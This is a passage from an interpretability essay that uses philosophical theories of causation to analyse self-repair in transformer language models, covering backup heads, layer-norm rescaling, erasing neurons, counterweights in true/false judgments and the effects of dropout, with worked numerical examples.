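The process must also include more than layer 18 and the output. Collins shows why with an electronic vote in which a light goes on after two yes votes or two no votes. If Suzy and Billy vote yes and Biff abstains, Suzy's vote helps to turn on the light. If Suzy votes yes and the other two vote no, the light still goes on but her vote doesn't help, although her vote and the light are intrinsically the same in both cases. A proper copy of the process must therefore contain all the causes that contributed. In a transformer, these are the actual outputs of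 every layer that added something relevant to the stream, including layer 20. We leave out layer 20's disposition to add more.

A researcher can make this copy by freezing the later layers at their original outputs, so here testing for quasi-dependence amounts to measuring the direct effect. In the invented network, the component with a direct effect of 4.0 causes "baseball" to rank first, since the lead would be −1.0 without it. The component with a direct effect of 2.0 does not, because the lead would still be 1.0. This seems to me the most useful of the three answers for layer 18, since it does not vary with how well the backup works. But it leaves out what a layer contributes through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect, so this method would miss most of what those layers do.

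Lewis gave up quasi-dependence partly because of a case in which a major and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. The sergeant's shout also reaches the soldiers, and the same process without the major would have made them advance, so quasi-dependence wrongly counts the shout as a cause. A network would raise the same problem if a later component received two signals and followed only the one from a particular source.

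### Causation as influence

Lewis (2000) considers what happens when a cause changes slightly, as well as when it is absent. Slightly changing Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, changes how and when the bottle breaks. The 15 replacement outputs that McGrath and colleagues used for each layer are alterations in this sense, but mostly distant ones, since they come from prompts about other facts. Scaling a layer's output by 0.9 or 1.1 would be closer to what Lewis had in mind.

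The results of small changes can differ sharply from the result of removal. Consider three versions of the backup in the small model y = x + f, with u = 1:

| Rule for the backup | y when x = 1 | y when x = 0.9 | y when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 if x = 1, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| f = 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f = 0.7(1 − x) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.7 |

The top row shows the rule that McGrath and colleagues wrote down. Removing x altogether changes nothing, but lowering it by a tenth nearly doubles the output, so x has a great deal of influence. The middle row gives the same outputs at x = 1 and x = 0, but no change to x affects y, so x has no influence. An experimenter who compared only the intact network with the fully ablated one could not tell these backups apart, even though Lewis's account gives opposite results for them.

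The bottom row is closest to Chinchilla, where compensation is reported to be approximately linear. In this row x influences the output at 30% of the rate it would have if the backup were frozen. The backup has more influence than x because nothing after it compensates for changes to f, so raising f by 0.1 raises y by 0.1. In the bottle story, small changes to Billy's throw make no difference because his stone never touches the bottle. In a transformer, every layer's output is added to the same sum. Influence therefore distinguishes Suzy from Billy but not layer 18 from layer 20, and it can rank the backup above the layer that contributed most.

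Even in the bottle story, Lewis's account needs a limit on how large a change may be. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his stone would have arrived first and changed how the bottle shattered, so Lewis must say that this change is too distant from what actually happened to count. In a network, a researcher can specify the size of a change exactly by scaling a layer's output by a chosen number, but still has to decide which range of numbers counts.

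Too many things also count as causes on this account. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined that rain in December delayed a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced when and how the forest burned, but most people would say it caused the delay and not the fire. Similarly, Chinchilla's late MLP layers influence the exact score of "baseball" by lowering it, but it would be strange to list them among the causes of the model's answering "baseball".

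## Rescaling and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads and, unlike McGrath and colleagues, let the network's final rescaling respond. This rescaling accounted for part of the repair. Their models included GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they used a million tokens of ordinary text.

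### Single heads on ordinary text

They measured self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect (DE − TE) on the logit of the correct next token, taken relative to the mean logit. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. If a head that raises the correct token's logit has negative self-repair, ablating it lowers that logit by more than the head's direct effect. They call this downstream breakage and set it aside.

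A head usually matters on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was partial, so ablating them still lowered the logit. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the network compensated on average for ablating either of two heads, but the amount of repair varied widely across 5,000 tokens. Another head had large direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to how much ablating the head changed the logit. A simple rule like the 70% recovery in Chinchilla's middle layers did not hold for single heads.

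Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of the Pythia models. In these models, the attention heads and MLP layer of each block read the residual stream at the same time, so no attention head or MLP layer comes after the last heads. Only the final rescaling could have responded to their removal.

### A smaller divisor

The rescaling step, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then applies fixed multipliers and offsets. Llama uses a variant that skips the subtraction. In both versions, the divisor is proportional to the length of the vector being divided.

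Suppose the final stream has 6 units along the direction that favours the answer, 2 of them from one head, and 8 units at right angles to it. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so if the network divides by this length, the answer's score is 0.600. Removing the head leaves 4 units along the answer direction and reduces the length to √(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.94. The score is then 4/8.94 ≈ 0.447, whereas it would be 0.400 if the divisor had stayed at 10. The direct effect is 0.200 and the total effect is 0.153, so the smaller divisor offsets about 24% of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

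Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for this case, in which nothing but the rescaling follows the head. Write L for the intact logit, and s and s′ for the divisor before and after the ablation. Rearranged, their formula gives

DE − TE = (s/s′ − 1) × (L − DE)

In the example this is 0.118 × 0.4 = 0.047. The last bracket is what the rest of the network contributes to the logit. The repair therefore depends on how much the stream shrinks and how much the other components already add to the token's logit, not on whether any of them does the same job as the head. If the rest of the network contributes 10 logits, a 2% increase from rescaling restores 0.2 logits.

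Rescaling can also overcompensate for a missing head. Suppose instead that the head writes 0.5 of the 6 units along the answer direction and 3 of the 8 units at right angles. Without it, the stream has 5.5 units along the answer direction and 5 at right angles. Its length is then 7.43, and the answer's reading is 0.740, higher than with the head. Rushing and Nanda observed this kind of rise when they zeroed a last-layer head in the smallest Pythia model.

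They also checked how often the divisor shrinks when another last-layer head in that model is ablated, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They suggest this happens because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum.

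### How much of the repair is rescaling

To estimate the share due to rescaling, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the remaining repair to the divisor. Across many layers, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw percentages gave extreme averages, and they regard the figure as a rough indication. A 30% average could mean that rescaling more than replaces the direct effect on 30% of tokens and does nothing on the rest. They also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If the network repairs half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

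Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated the direct effects of GPT-2 small's heads both with the divisor fixed and with the divisor recomputed after subtracting the head's output from the final stream. On average the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect, compared with 31% in the worked example. Their average ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show how often the change in the divisor made up for a loss. But it does show that the result depends on whether the direct effect includes the change in the divisor. If it does, as in their definition, rescaling is not self-repair.

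They then trained GPT-2 small further while replacing each normalisation step in turn with one that divides by a constant. The two calculations then agreed exactly. Prediction error on held-out text was 3.08 for the altered model, 3.10 for the original, and 3.01 for a model given the same extra training with its normalisation intact. A divisor that varies with the input evidently adds little to GPT-2 small's performance. This fits Rushing and Nanda's view that rescaling repairs losses as a side effect of the arithmetic and not as a learned protection.

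Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could have produced the backups that their conditional co-ablation method found in GPT-2 small. They repeated the method with every divisor in the network fixed at its intact value. The AUC for recovering the documented backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero to below zero.

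The worked example shows how rescaling can distort such a ranking. A bystander component writes 1 of the 4 units that remain along the answer direction. Ablating it lowers the reading by 0.070 when the head is present and by 0.096 when the head is gone, though it wrote the same vector both times. With the divisor fixed at 10, the loss is 0.100 in both cases. A method that selects components whose effects grow will misclassify some bystanders as backups unless it fixes the divisor.

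Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for rescaling when they studied how neurons respond to graded changes in an earlier signal. They examined one neuron in each of three models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), using 50 pairs of true and false statements per model. In the intact network, each neuron opposed the model's correct verdict. When they pushed the earlier signal far enough towards the opposite verdict, the neuron switched to supporting the correct one. A change in the divisor alone could not have caused this switch, because it would have multiplied the neuron's contribution by s/s′, which is always positive.

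They also calculated the most of the change that rescaling could explain. The largest share was 4.5%, in Qwen, where the neuron's contribution was −2.86 in the intact model and rose by 6.94. The ratio s/s′ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have raised the contribution by 0.11 × 2.86 ≈ 0.31. In half of the twelve cases they checked, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

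The estimates of 30% and 4.5% need not conflict, because they come from different interventions and are shares of different quantities. Deleting a helpful component usually shortens the stream, but replacing its signal with an opposite one, sometimes a larger one, may lengthen it, as happened in Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues make this point and recommend keeping the divisor fixed in studies that delete components. The quantities also matter. A 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, which is a large part of a head's direct effect of 0.5. The same rescaling adds only 0.02 to the contribution of a neuron that supplies 1 logit, which is a small part of a change of several logits. The 81% that the backups retained is a different measure again, based on squared changes to all the logits.

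### Neurons that erase less

Rescaling leaves most of the repair in Rushing and Nanda's models unexplained. They traced some of the rest to neurons in the last MLP layer that lower a token's logit when an earlier component raises it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7. They call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head. If a third component drives both, the neuron will still subtract 0.7 after the head is ablated.

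Their clearest example was a head just before the last MLP layer of the smallest Pythia model. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and found the neuron responsible for the most repair on each. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after they ablated the head. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that token's logit in the intact model, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the erasure.

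A few neurons often account for much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP layer, and on more than 40% of the tokens where the chosen head had its largest direct effects, a single neuron restored at least 10% of that effect. The neurons that repair most vary across tokens. In the smallest Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These few neurons are only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly change, and the other 40% make small changes that mostly cancel out. The largest repairs can therefore add up to more than the head's whole direct effect. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was an eraser on average, so other neurons must have repaired the loss in a different way.

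### Whether anything was held back

Repair by rescaling is not preemption, because the head was not keeping a backup from acting. The head is a single cause that affects the answer by two opposing routes. In the worked example, the other components supply 4 units along the answer direction with or without the head. Those units become 0.400 after division by 10 with the head present, and 0.447 after division by 8.94 without it. The head adds 0.200 directly but reduces the others' contribution by 0.047 by lengthening the stream, so its total effect is 0.153.

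Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't distinguish rescaling from a backup. Suppose the effect is a reading above 0.42. Removing the head leaves the reading at 0.447, so the effect does not depend on the head. If the model includes the divisor as a variable, the definition allows us to hold it at 10, and then removing the head lowers the reading to 0.400. So the head counts as a cause by itself, just as Suzy's throw does when we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hits the bottle, although this network has no backup corresponding to Billy's throw. Seeing the effect disappear when we hold another variable fixed therefore doesn't show that there was a backup.

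Final rescaling also cannot explain why the same token keeps the highest logit. It divides every logit by the same positive number (ignoring the fixed offsets that some models add afterwards), so it can widen or narrow a lead but not reverse it. If GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" after an ablation, the other components' combined contribution must already have been higher for "Mary" before the division.

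Anti-erasure is closer to preemption than rescaling is, since the neuron changes what it writes. But after the head is ablated, the neuron stops writing against the token without starting to write in its favour. It was never a substitute for the head, whose output had caused it to write against the token.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis, which they call iterative inference, that would involve real preemption. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the answer that each layer refines. Several heads can do a given job, and the first to detect that it is needed does it and signals that it is done, so later heads contribute less. They found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on ordinary text. These heads also began copying names on the original task when given the stream that the main name movers read. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head that contributes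 less when its own output is added to the stream it reads, as it would if that output signalled that the job was done.

They call this discussion speculative and also give evidence against it. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired, perhaps because models always need them or because some tasks are too complex for several heads to duplicate.

### Reading a small ablation effect

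The invented examples show that a component with a large direct effect and a small total effect isn't necessarily redundant, though it is often taken to be. The table gives the loss from ablating a second component, first with the original head present and then with it removed. A negative loss means the score rises.

| Second component | Loss with the head present | Loss with the head removed |
|---|---|---|
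| Backup that adds 1 only when the head is gone | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron that subtracts 0.7 while the head is active | −0.7 | 0 |
| Bystander, divisor free to change | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| Bystander, divisor fixed | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Only the backup can take over the head's function. Its ablation effect grows once the head is removed, while the eraser's falls to zero, so conditional co-ablation would rank the backup high and the eraser low. Fixing the divisor keeps the bystander from looking like a weak backup. Running all three checks requires a second ablation, so removing only the head cannot distinguish these cases. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can change the stream's length the most, or freezing the normalisation during the ablation.

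They are less worried about circuit searches, which only have to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a partial repair seldom hides an important one. Repair can still affect the result for components near the threshold, where a change in the divisor or in a few neurons can decide whether a head is included. It can also hide an important component on particular prompts where the repair is complete.

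## Counterweights in models that judge true and false

Rushing and Nanda found erasing neurons that lower a token's score in the intact network and lower it less when an earlier head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair works this way, without another component taking over. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so a component that switches on looks the same as one that gradually suppresses less. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

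### The statements and the core neurons

The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt gives a statement and asks whether it is true or false. The true statements come from a public list of about 1,200 facts. The researchers made a false partner for each one by replacing its last part with another item of the same kind, such as a different sport for the same athlete. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit across spellings of the correct verdict minus the average across spellings of the wrong one.

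In Llama, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for much of the verdict, and in each of the other models a pair of neurons did. The researchers call these neurons the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. In Llama, the margin summed over a pair of statements fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

They describe this as the core's share of the verdict, but the swap probably overstates that share because it replaces the core's signal with its opposite instead of removing it. If the core carried the whole difference between true and false, the swap would reverse the margin, and the same formula would give a share of 200%. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the signal, removing the signal should lower the margin about half as much as reversing the signal does, so the core's share is probably closer to a quarter.

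The researchers then looked for later components that respond to the core. They chose candidates from the weights alone, before running any intervention. Most were neurons, and the rest were similarly small parts of attention heads and MLP layers. Each candidate writes a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, that strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "fake" or their equivalents in other languages. Of the 97 candidates, 81 come after a core neuron and so can respond to it.

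### Any ablation as a dose

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint and says nothing about which statement it came from, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value. Conversely, replacing the activation with any value v amounts to the dose

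λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of 2 × 2/(1 − 3) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement it is a dose of 2 × 2/(3 − 1) = +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Zeroing the neuron therefore doesn't remove the signal in either case, though someone who did it would believe they had removed the same thing both times.

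Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 only if the average over the dataset equals the pair's midpoint. When a neuron hardly distinguishes the two statements, the denominator is small and the dose can be large, reaching a magnitude of 5.1 in the study's data. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from a statement with the same verdict, and near −1 if the verdict is opposite. This may partly explain why McGrath and colleagues got widely different results from single replacements in Chinchilla.

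### A straight line with a negative slope

To measure what a candidate contributes at a given dose, the researchers set the core to that dose and replaced the candidate's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the same dose. The fall in the margin is the contribution, E. A positive E means that the candidate supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

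E = own + γ × λ

Here, *own* is the contribution when the core's signal is gone, and γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. The study calls a candidate with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay, because it passes on the core's signal.

A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model and 1 after the signal is removed. Researchers running an ablation study would record a repair of 3, although the ablation changes only the dose and leaves both coefficients the same.

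Unlike this example, the strongest real counterweights have a negative "own" value. The table gives the contributions, in logits, calculated from the fitted lines for the neuron the study features from each model.

| Model | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Gemma | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 |
| Qwen | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
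| Mistral | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |

All four neurons still oppose the verdict when the core's signal is gone, but less strongly. They begin to support it only when the core's signal is reversed, and Qwen's neuron does so only after more than a full inversion. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. With the core inverted, the Gemma neuron restores 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. Overriding Llama's neuron under the same inversion reduces the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

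### How well the line fits

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 candidates, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. A curved response could also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a response is linear. Of the other 13 candidates, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

To test the linear shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1 and measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines missed by a median of 9% of each candidate's range and explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at the new doses. The predictions were this accurate only because the study gave each candidate separate values of own for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each candidate's average.

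Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments, which assumes no law, left about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, and a curve through the three original points left about a sixth. The researchers accept that the response bends slightly and claim only that a line describes it to a first approximation. The approximation is still informative, because a line would fit much worse if the component stayed off until the signal fell below some level and then switched on. The responses flatten out past full inversion, so the linear law covers only the range between a neuron's two natural values.

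The slope tends to be steeper when the vector a core neuron writes more closely matches the weights a candidate uses to read the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign. It also correlates with the candidate's effect in the intact model about as well as with the slope, so it is weak evidence that the weights determine the slope in particular. The versions of these models without instruction training have counterweights in the same neurons, which is better evidence that counterweights are a lasting feature.

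### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The purpose of one previously known counterweight is fairly clear. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that lower the score of the correct name. They found that on ordinary text the head mainly stops the model from repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which already appears in the sentence. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

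The head's weights fit this description. In an idealised test, the head attends most strongly to the token the model is predicting for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

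On the name task, the head writes against "Mary" because the name movers have written in favour of it. Ablating the name movers leaves the head nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions. The remaining 61% included heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to support the answer after the ablation. The researchers concluded that these backup heads work by a different mechanism.

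Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same task. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy with the two names swapped. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, and seven of them follow the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope (−0.89), followed by head 11.2 (−0.13). The seven include name mover 10.0 and four of the documented backups. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

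The tenth head, negative name mover 11.10, has a curved response because it reacts to the core largely through 10.7. Setting 10.7 to the same dose as the core straightened the curve and made the slope almost four times as steep. So a counterweight's slope depends on which other components are free to respond.

They conclude from these results that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of opposition that was already active. This is convincing for 10.7, but the effects seem too small for the documented backups. The slopes of the six backups that can respond add up to about 0.26, while the backups' direct contributions rose by 1.11 when Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers. The comparison is rough because the two studies removed different heads and measured different effects.

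One possible reason for the gap is that at a dose of 0 the name movers still write, but split their output evenly between the two names. If a backup responds to whether any name has been copied, not which one, its input would change little at any dose, whereas zero ablation would trigger it.

### One cause with two opposing routes

In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow described a cause that both raises and lowers the risk of the same effect. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Tanis and Rosendaal, in *Venous and Arterial Thrombosis during Oral Contraceptive Use*, put pill users' risk of a clot in a vein at three to six times that of non-users. According to The Conversation's *Don't panic about the pill*, the rates in pregnancy and birth are at least ten times higher than with any pill.

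The routes can cancel. Suppose the relative risk of a clot is 1 for a woman who is neither pregnant nor on the pill, 4 on the pill, and 40 in pregnancy. If a share p of the women not taking the pill are pregnant, their average risk is (1 − p) + 40p = 1 + 39p, which equals 4 when p is 1/13, or about 8%. In such a group, taking the pill would not change the average risk, although it would cause clots in some users.

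Christopher Hitchcock distinguishes a cause's net effect from its component effects. The net effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else is free to respond. A component effect is the change in the outcome through one route, with the other routes held fixed. James Woodward distinguishes a total cause, which has a net effect, from a contributing cause, which makes a difference along at least one route. In Hesslow's example, the pill is a contributing cause of thrombosis even in the group where it is not a total cause.

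The total effect of an ablation is a net effect, and the direct effect is one of its components. Suppose that the core adds 8λ directly to the margin and that the counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 is the only other component that affects it. The margin is 8 − 2 = 6 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0 + 1 = 1 with the signal removed (λ = 0). The net effect is 5, the sum of +8 along the direct route and −3 through the counterweight.

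A counterweight differs from preemption, though both involve two routes with opposite signs. In preemption, Suzy's throw breaks the bottle and also stops Billy from breaking it, so without her throw his stone becomes the cause. A pure counterweight, like an erasing neuron, only stops subtracting when the core's signal is removed. If the verdict survives, the components that sustain it were already supporting it. Ablating the core prevents something that was lowering the score, which philosophers call double prevention.

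### Whether anything is recruited

Ahmad and colleagues claim that deletion removes opposition and doesn't recruit new support. Their main evidence is the straight line, but a backup can also produce one. Suppose a backup could contribute 3 to the margin, and the core's signal suppresses it in proportion to the signal's strength, so that E = 3 − 3λ. This line has the same slope as the counterweight's in the worked example.

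| Component | own | γ | Intact | Signal removed | Recorded repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup held fully silent | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup held partly back | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pure counterweight | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Worked example | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The component's contribution in the intact model helps separate these cases, while the slope and straightness of the line do not. If the contribution is negative, the component was opposing the verdict, and at least some of the repair comes from weakening that opposition. If it is zero or positive, there was no opposition to weaken.

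However, a negative contribution at rest isn't quite enough to rule out recruitment. In the worked example, 2 of the repair of 3 comes from the component ceasing to oppose, and the other 1 is support that the intact model's behaviour did not show. On the researchers' reading, that support was there all along but outweighed. By the same reasoning, the fully silent backup also had a contribution of 3 all along, which the core cancelled exactly. The arithmetic is the same in both cases if the component simply adds up its inputs. To rule out recruitment on any reading, the contribution must be negative at rest and still not positive after the signal is removed.

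Based on the study's fitted lines, 33 of the 52 counterweights pass this check, including the four in the earlier table and most of the others with steep slopes. The other 19 support the verdict once the signal is gone, though nearly all contribute very little. Around ten of these already support it in the intact model. Two in Mistral contribute about 0.2 in the intact model and 0.25 to 0.30 once the signal is removed, so they look like ordinary contributors whose effect the core slightly reduces, although the line fits both poorly.

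The study reports only slopes for the heads of GPT-2 small, so checking whether they oppose the answer requires other evidence. Some of the documented backup heads have negative slopes, which makes them counterweights by the study's definition. But Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups as a group supported the right name in the intact network.

A test on another model also distinguishes backup heads from copy-suppression heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed heads that retrieve information from the prompt in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the backup heads' contributions rose while copy suppression faded. The experimenters then removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the input to selected later heads. The backup heads no longer responded, which suggests that they react to changes elsewhere in the computation, whereas copy suppression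 did depend on the direct input. The match between weights in the dose study covers only direct connections, so it would miss such backups.

Another result fits badly with fixed slopes. In Mistral, changing both core neurons at a low dose moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, whereas with fixed slopes the effects would add exactly. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is changed. If so, the two core neurons are partly redundant for the counterweights, like the inputs to an OR gate, and changing only one hides part of the response.

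The candidates were also selected for writing words about truth or falsity, so a backup that wrote anything else would not have been tested. The study covers one task, read at one position, and the researchers say it does not rule out a component that stays inactive until an ablation. On ordinary text the repairing neurons vary, though Rushing and Nanda noticed that they often stay the same within one prompt. A fixed set of counterweights for one question is compatible with this, but it is weak evidence about how much of the repair elsewhere comes from counterweights.

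### Activations outside the natural range

The dose scale also makes an older objection to ablation more precise. An ablation can give a component a value that no real text would produce, and later layers may then behave in ways they never do in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared altered activations with natural ones and found that three common intervention methods cause shifts of this kind. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore the directions in which the activations moved, but others are "pernicious" and activate pathways that are dormant on natural inputs.

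A dormant pathway of this kind could easily be mistaken for a backup. If a component responds only when a name mover's output is zero, and no sentence makes it zero, the network would still recover if the name mover were zeroed. But the component would not act as a backup on any sentence the model might meet. Halpern suggests excluding doubtful causes by asking how normal the imagined alternative is. Here, that can be measured by checking whether the replacement value is among those the replaced component takes on real text.

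Some common ablations do badly by this standard. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives GPT-2 small's name movers, and found that the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of sentence pairs at head 9.9 and 40% at head 9.6. Their own doses stay inside that range and so avoid extreme values, but they can still create combinations of activations that may never occur on real text. A core neuron given its partner's activation holds a natural value, while the rest of the residual stream still carries information from the original statement.

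## What dropout rewards in a model small enough to solve

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so networks trained with it are often exposed to the zeros that zero ablation produces. Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout created the backup heads in GPT-2 small is natural, since a network that keeps losing parts would seem to need spares. According to *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), dropout is meant to reduce overfitting by preventing harmful co-adaptation, in which hidden units come to rely on one another.

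The effect of dropout can be calculated exactly in a linear model, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In such a model, dropout does not produce spares.

### The penalty

The model has n inputs x₁ to xₙ and computes Σ wᵢxᵢ. Its loss is the squared difference between this sum and a target y. In training, dropout keeps each input with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise replaces it with zero. It also divides the kept inputs by q, so that the sum stays the same on average. Averaged over all the random choices, the loss is

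(y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + c Σ wᵢ²xᵢ², where c = (1 − q)/q

The formula follows from the rule that the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average error is y − Σ wᵢxᵢ, which gives the first term. The second term is the variance of the error. If rᵢ is 1 when dropout keeps input i and 0 when it doesn't, then rᵢ has variance q(1 − q), so rᵢ/q has variance q(1 − q)/q² = c. Dropout keeps or drops each input independently, so the variances of the inputs' contributions add up, and each is c(wᵢxᵢ)².

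The noise affects the penalty only through its variance. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) obtains the same penalty by multiplying the inputs by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance c, which almost never sets an input to exactly zero. So in a linear model, dropout rewards an output that stays steady under noise, and removing inputs is just one way to add noise.

### Ten inputs with the same signal

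Suppose that all n inputs equal 1 and the target is 1. Without dropout, any weights that sum to 1 give a loss of zero, including a weight of 1 on one input and 0 on the rest. Gradient descent does not favor any particular split, because the slope of the loss is the same for every weight. All the weights therefore change by the same amount and keep their initial differences.

With dropout, the loss is (1 − Σ wᵢ)² + c Σ wᵢ². Setting its slope with respect to wᵢ to zero gives c wᵢ = 1 − Σ wⱼ. The right-hand side is the same for every i, so all the weights are equal, and each is

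w = 1/(n + c)

With ten inputs and q = 0.5, c is 1, each weight is 1/11, and the output is 10/11, or about 0.91. The table compares these weights with others.

| Weights on the ten inputs | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 on two inputs, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 on each | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
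| 1/11 on each | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.091 |

Spreading the signal over ten inputs removes most of the penalty, and making the weights slightly too small removes a little more. With q = 0.9, the weights are still equal, but the output is 0.99.

In practice, training draws new random choices at each step and never computes the average loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separate the effect of the changed average loss from the effect of the random updates. In the example, a step that keeps eight inputs produces a sum of 16/11 and lowers their weights, while one that keeps three produces 6/11 and raises theirs, so the weights keep fluctuating around 1/11. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, studied the weights during training and found that their relation to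 the penalty is subtler than one would expect from the average loss.

### A shared signal

Removing one input from the solved model lowers the output from 10/11 to 9/11, a tenth of its value. Removing two lowers it by two tenths, and so on. The separate losses add up to the whole output, whereas for the OR gate with two sufficient inputs they came to only 4% of the joint loss. The ten inputs therefore share the signal. If they duplicated it, each one, or each small group, would be enough for the full output. A plain sum can't contain duplicates, because ten inputs that each supplied the full output would add up to 10.

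This model contains no backup either, so the direct effect and the total effect of each input are both 1/11.

Whether an event is overdetermined depends on how the sum is used. The exact output of 10/11 depends on every input, so each input is a cause of it on the simple test. But if a later unit is active exactly when the sum exceeds 0.5, its activity depends on no single input. Six inputs give 6/11 (about 0.545) and five give 5/11 (about 0.455), so the unit stays active if any four inputs are removed. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any five inputs together are a cause, and each input is only part of one. There are 252 such groups, and each input belongs to half of them.

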